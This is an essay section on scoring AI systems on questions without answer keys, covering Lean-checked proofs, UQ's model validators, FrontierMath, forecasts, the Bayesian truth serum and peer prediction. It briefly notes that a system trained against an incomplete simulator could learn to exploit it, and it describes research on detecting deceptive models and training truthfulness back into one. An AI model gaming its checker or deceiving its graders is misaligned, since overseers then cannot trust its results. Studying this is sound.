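A formal proof can also be correct but prove less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of new results from an internal model. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and for about 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

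Even so, the record of these papers is good evidence for formal checking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts three withdrawn proofs and 14 that needed repairs in the first few days. All three withdrawn papers lacked Lean code.

Software tests apply the same principle to programs, although tests that are too specific reject working code, as they did in SWE-bench Verified. Engineers can test a design in a simulator, which is inexpensive and repeatable but only as accurate as its model of the world. A simulator that leaves out wind would pass a bridge that would collapse in a storm, and a system trained against it might learn to design such bridges.

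The final test of a new route to ibuprofen, for example, is for a chemist to follow it in the laboratory and measure how much of the drug it produces and how pure the drug is. A failure is harder to interpret than a success because the chemist may have made a mistake. If such mistakes make a sound route fail 20% of the time, one failure is weak evidence against a route, but a sound route would fail three independent attempts less than 1% of the time.

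All these checkers need a definition of success, and nobody can write a program that separates good explanations of *Stegosaurus* plates from bad ones. Even in mathematics, a checker doesn't measure everything mathematicians value. Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks establish that the code proves the statement but don't explain the proof. Alpöge published no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A checker would give this proof the same mark as a short one full of new ideas.

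### Questions nobody has answered

A benchmark can also ask questions that nobody has answered yet. A model cannot have memorised the answers, and a correct answer is useful in itself. But someone has to be able to recognise a correct answer without an answer key.

To build *UQ* (Unsolved Questions), Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with about three million unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept only old, popular questions with no answers at all, which left 33,916. Language models then removed those that seemed easy, vague or impossible to answer objectively, which left 7,685. Human reviewers selected the final 500, mostly in mathematics and science. The filter for objectivity probably removed many contested questions, so UQ covers open problems more than ones experts disagree on.

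Since there is no answer key, language-model "validators" screen the answers before people check them. A typical validator identifies the question an answer seems to address, looks for errors of fact and logic, and judges whether the whole answer is correct. It repeats each check several times and rejects the answer if any check fails.

To measure how well this works, Nie and colleagues ran validators, which weren't shown the answer key, on 500 responses to HLE questions. The figures for the most precise validator imply that it accepted 40 responses, of which 16 matched the key, and rejected another 49 that matched it. Some of the other 24 it accepted may have been right, since HLE's key has many errors, but even so the method can hardly be called reliable. The rankings were also unreliable, since each of four models came first under at least one validator. By contrast, the order of the search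 systems that Voorhees studied hardly depended on which human assessor judged the results.

In UQ, 144 questions had an answer that passed the validators. People checked 91 of these questions and found that only 10 had a correct answer. A common fault was citing references that don't exist, which the validators had missed.

UQ also depends on volunteers, and the project seems to have stalled. The leaderboard in UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* still lists 10 solved questions and only nine models, and the latest news item there is from August 2025. GPT-5's answers passed the validators on 88 questions, more than any other model's, but none of those questions counts as solved, perhaps only because few people have checked the answers.

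Epoch AI avoids this bottleneck by choosing problems whose solutions a program can check. Its *About FrontierMath* describes a set of unsolved mathematics problems, each with its own checking program. One was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The order 668 was the smallest multiple of 4 with no known example. There are far too many grids to try them all, but a program can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in moments and would accept any grid that works.

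The set had grown to 50 problems by the end of July 2026. In August, a researcher from Anthropic reported that three people and Claude had solved the matrix problem, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* provisionally marks it as solved by AI. Solved problems leave the set, so Epoch AI doesn't give models a percentage score.

The method favours problems whose solution is a particular object. If no such object exists, no submission can pass. Epoch AI estimates that this or a similar obstacle affects 10% to 40% of the problems. It has also dropped two problems because the programs that checked them couldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

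Here too, people have to judge importance, because the program can only check whether a solution is correct. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, the mathematician Will Brian had rated the first problem that AI solved "Moderately Interesting" and thought a solution would be publishable. Epoch AI later removed the problem because, in hindsight, it wasn't notable enough.

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a second set, of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. A model can solve each one by either proving or disproving it in Lean. With one attempt and a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two in September 2026, and four other models solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, it solved five in all, at a cost of more than $220,000.

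These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability because the models also have to formalise their proofs. For an earlier Erdős problem, an OpenAI model produced an 18-page proof, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Most of those lines derived a known result that the human-readable proof could cite.

AI has now solved some of the most famous open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the solution in September, with a Lean version. Such successes show what AI can do but not how often it succeeds. A fixed list also includes the problems AI fails to solve, which is why Epoch AI calls its set a "denominator". OpenAI's October results covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had posed, or 9%. That rate isn't directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 3%,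 because the problems, models and requirements for formal proof differed.

### Forecasts that later events settle

Outside mathematics, a test builder can turn a contested question into a forecast and score it once the outcome is known. If "Which of these two drugs works better?" has two defensible answers today, the test builder can instead ask "Will the trial results due next June favour the first drug?" If a model gives a 70% probability that they will, a simple squared penalty is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if they do and 0.7² = 0.49 if they don't. Unlike scoring against the share of experts who support each answer, this method rewards a model that is right when most experts are wrong.

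A single outcome is weak evidence of which model forecasts better. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time, and one model always says 70% while another says 60%. The better model's average advantage is only 0.01 per question, while the difference on any one question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The advantage would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 340 independent questions.

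The wait is a more serious problem for research. By the time a five-year forecast can be checked, the model that made it is long out of date. Making some questions precise enough to settle also defeats their purpose, as when a citation count is used to measure a result's importance.

### Rewarding informative answers without a key

Scoring rules normally need an observed outcome. *Collective Revelation* explains that asking people to predict each other's answers can remove this need. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a well-known method of this kind. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The score for an answer is high if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

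score = log₂(actual share / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric one. A second part of the score, left out here, rewards accurate predictions.

This can favour honesty even for people in the minority, because they treat their own opinion as evidence about others'. Suppose everyone starts out thinking it equally likely that 20% or 40% of experts favour Y, with the rest favouring X. An expert who favours Y has some evidence for the 40% case, and Bayes' rule raises its probability from 1/2 to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) = 2/3. That expert predicts that 33% of experts favour Y, while one who favours X predicts 29%.

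| Actual share of Y | Average prediction for Y | Score for answering Y | Score for answering X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30.4% | +0.40 | −0.21 |
| 20% | 29.5% | −0.56 | +0.18 |

The expert who favours Y gives the first row a probability of 2/3, so the honest answer, Y, has an expected score of +0.08, while X has one of −0.08. This holds even though the expert knows that Y is the minority view.

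A related method uses the same comparison to choose an answer. If 30% of people pick Y but people predicted on average that only 20% would, Y is "surprisingly popular", and the method selects it over X, the majority's answer. Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* notes that, unlike a prediction market, the method works even if no one ever learns the truth. But it can select a wrong answer, because a fashionable mistake can also be more common than people expect.

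Some evidence suggests that the truth serum works on people. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports studies that asked people whether they recognised brand names and scientific terms, a third of which the researchers had invented. The serum heavily penalised people who claimed to know the invented ones, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. However, recognising a brand name is much simpler than judging a theory. Lehmann (2024) reviewed such methods and found that most are hard to test because they are too complex to explain easily to participants.

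Language models can do the calculations themselves. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply a related method, peer prediction, as follows:

1. Several models answer the same question.
2. Another model, which they call the expert, estimates the probability that one of them, the target, would give the answer it gave.
3. The expert reads the answer of a different model, the source, and makes the estimate again.
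4. The source earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
5. The models swap roles until each has been the source for every other.

If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.5, the source scores ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92. An evasive answer that leaves the estimate at 0.2 scores zero.

The expert can be much weaker than the models it helps to score. Qiu and colleagues took a model with 8 billion parameters that earlier training had made less truthful, and retrained it with rewards from an expert with only 0.135 billion parameters. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness. An ordinary model judge did worse than random guessing when judging deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100 times.

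This is promising for questions that people can't grade, but its guarantee fits contested questions poorly. Qiu and colleagues prove that no model gains by lying if the others are honest, as long as they all start from the same probabilities. On contested questions, experts often disagree because they start from different probabilities.

They also prove an approximate version for models with different starting points, which requires large, varied groups of models and experts. Suppose there are four possible answers, starting probabilities differ by a factor of at most about 2.7, and one answer can change the probability of another by at most the same factor. Their formula then requires about 1,470 answering models and as many experts to guarantee, with 95% probability, that no model's expected gain from lying exceeds 0.1. Their experiments suggest that the method may work with far fewer,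 but the guarantee would not apply.

Peer prediction can also reward honest answers that are wrong. If several models learned the same mistake from the same textbooks, each model's wrong answer helps predict the others', so they all earn points for it. The method is therefore better at detecting dishonest answers than incorrect ones.

### Which method suits which question

The table covers the six reasons a question can seem to have several acceptable answers. The methods in the last column need extra care or measure only part of what matters.

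| Kind of question | Methods that fit well | Methods that help in part |
|---|---|---|
| One answer in different words | Single key with a model grader | List of accepted wordings |
| Underspecified item | Rewording, then a single key; list with an answer for each reading | Expert review; rubric with conditional criteria |
| Any one of many solutions | Program, proof checker, simulation or laboratory test | Expert review; rubric; list, if the solutions are few |
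| Several hypotheses fit the evidence | Expert review of balance and argument; rubric that credits any justified choice | Expert shares; later events; peer prediction |
| Different standards or aims | Expert review; rubric with conditional criteria | Expert shares; peer prediction; single key, if the question fixes the standard |
| Open problem | Proof checker or other program | Expert review; later events; model validators that screen answers for people |
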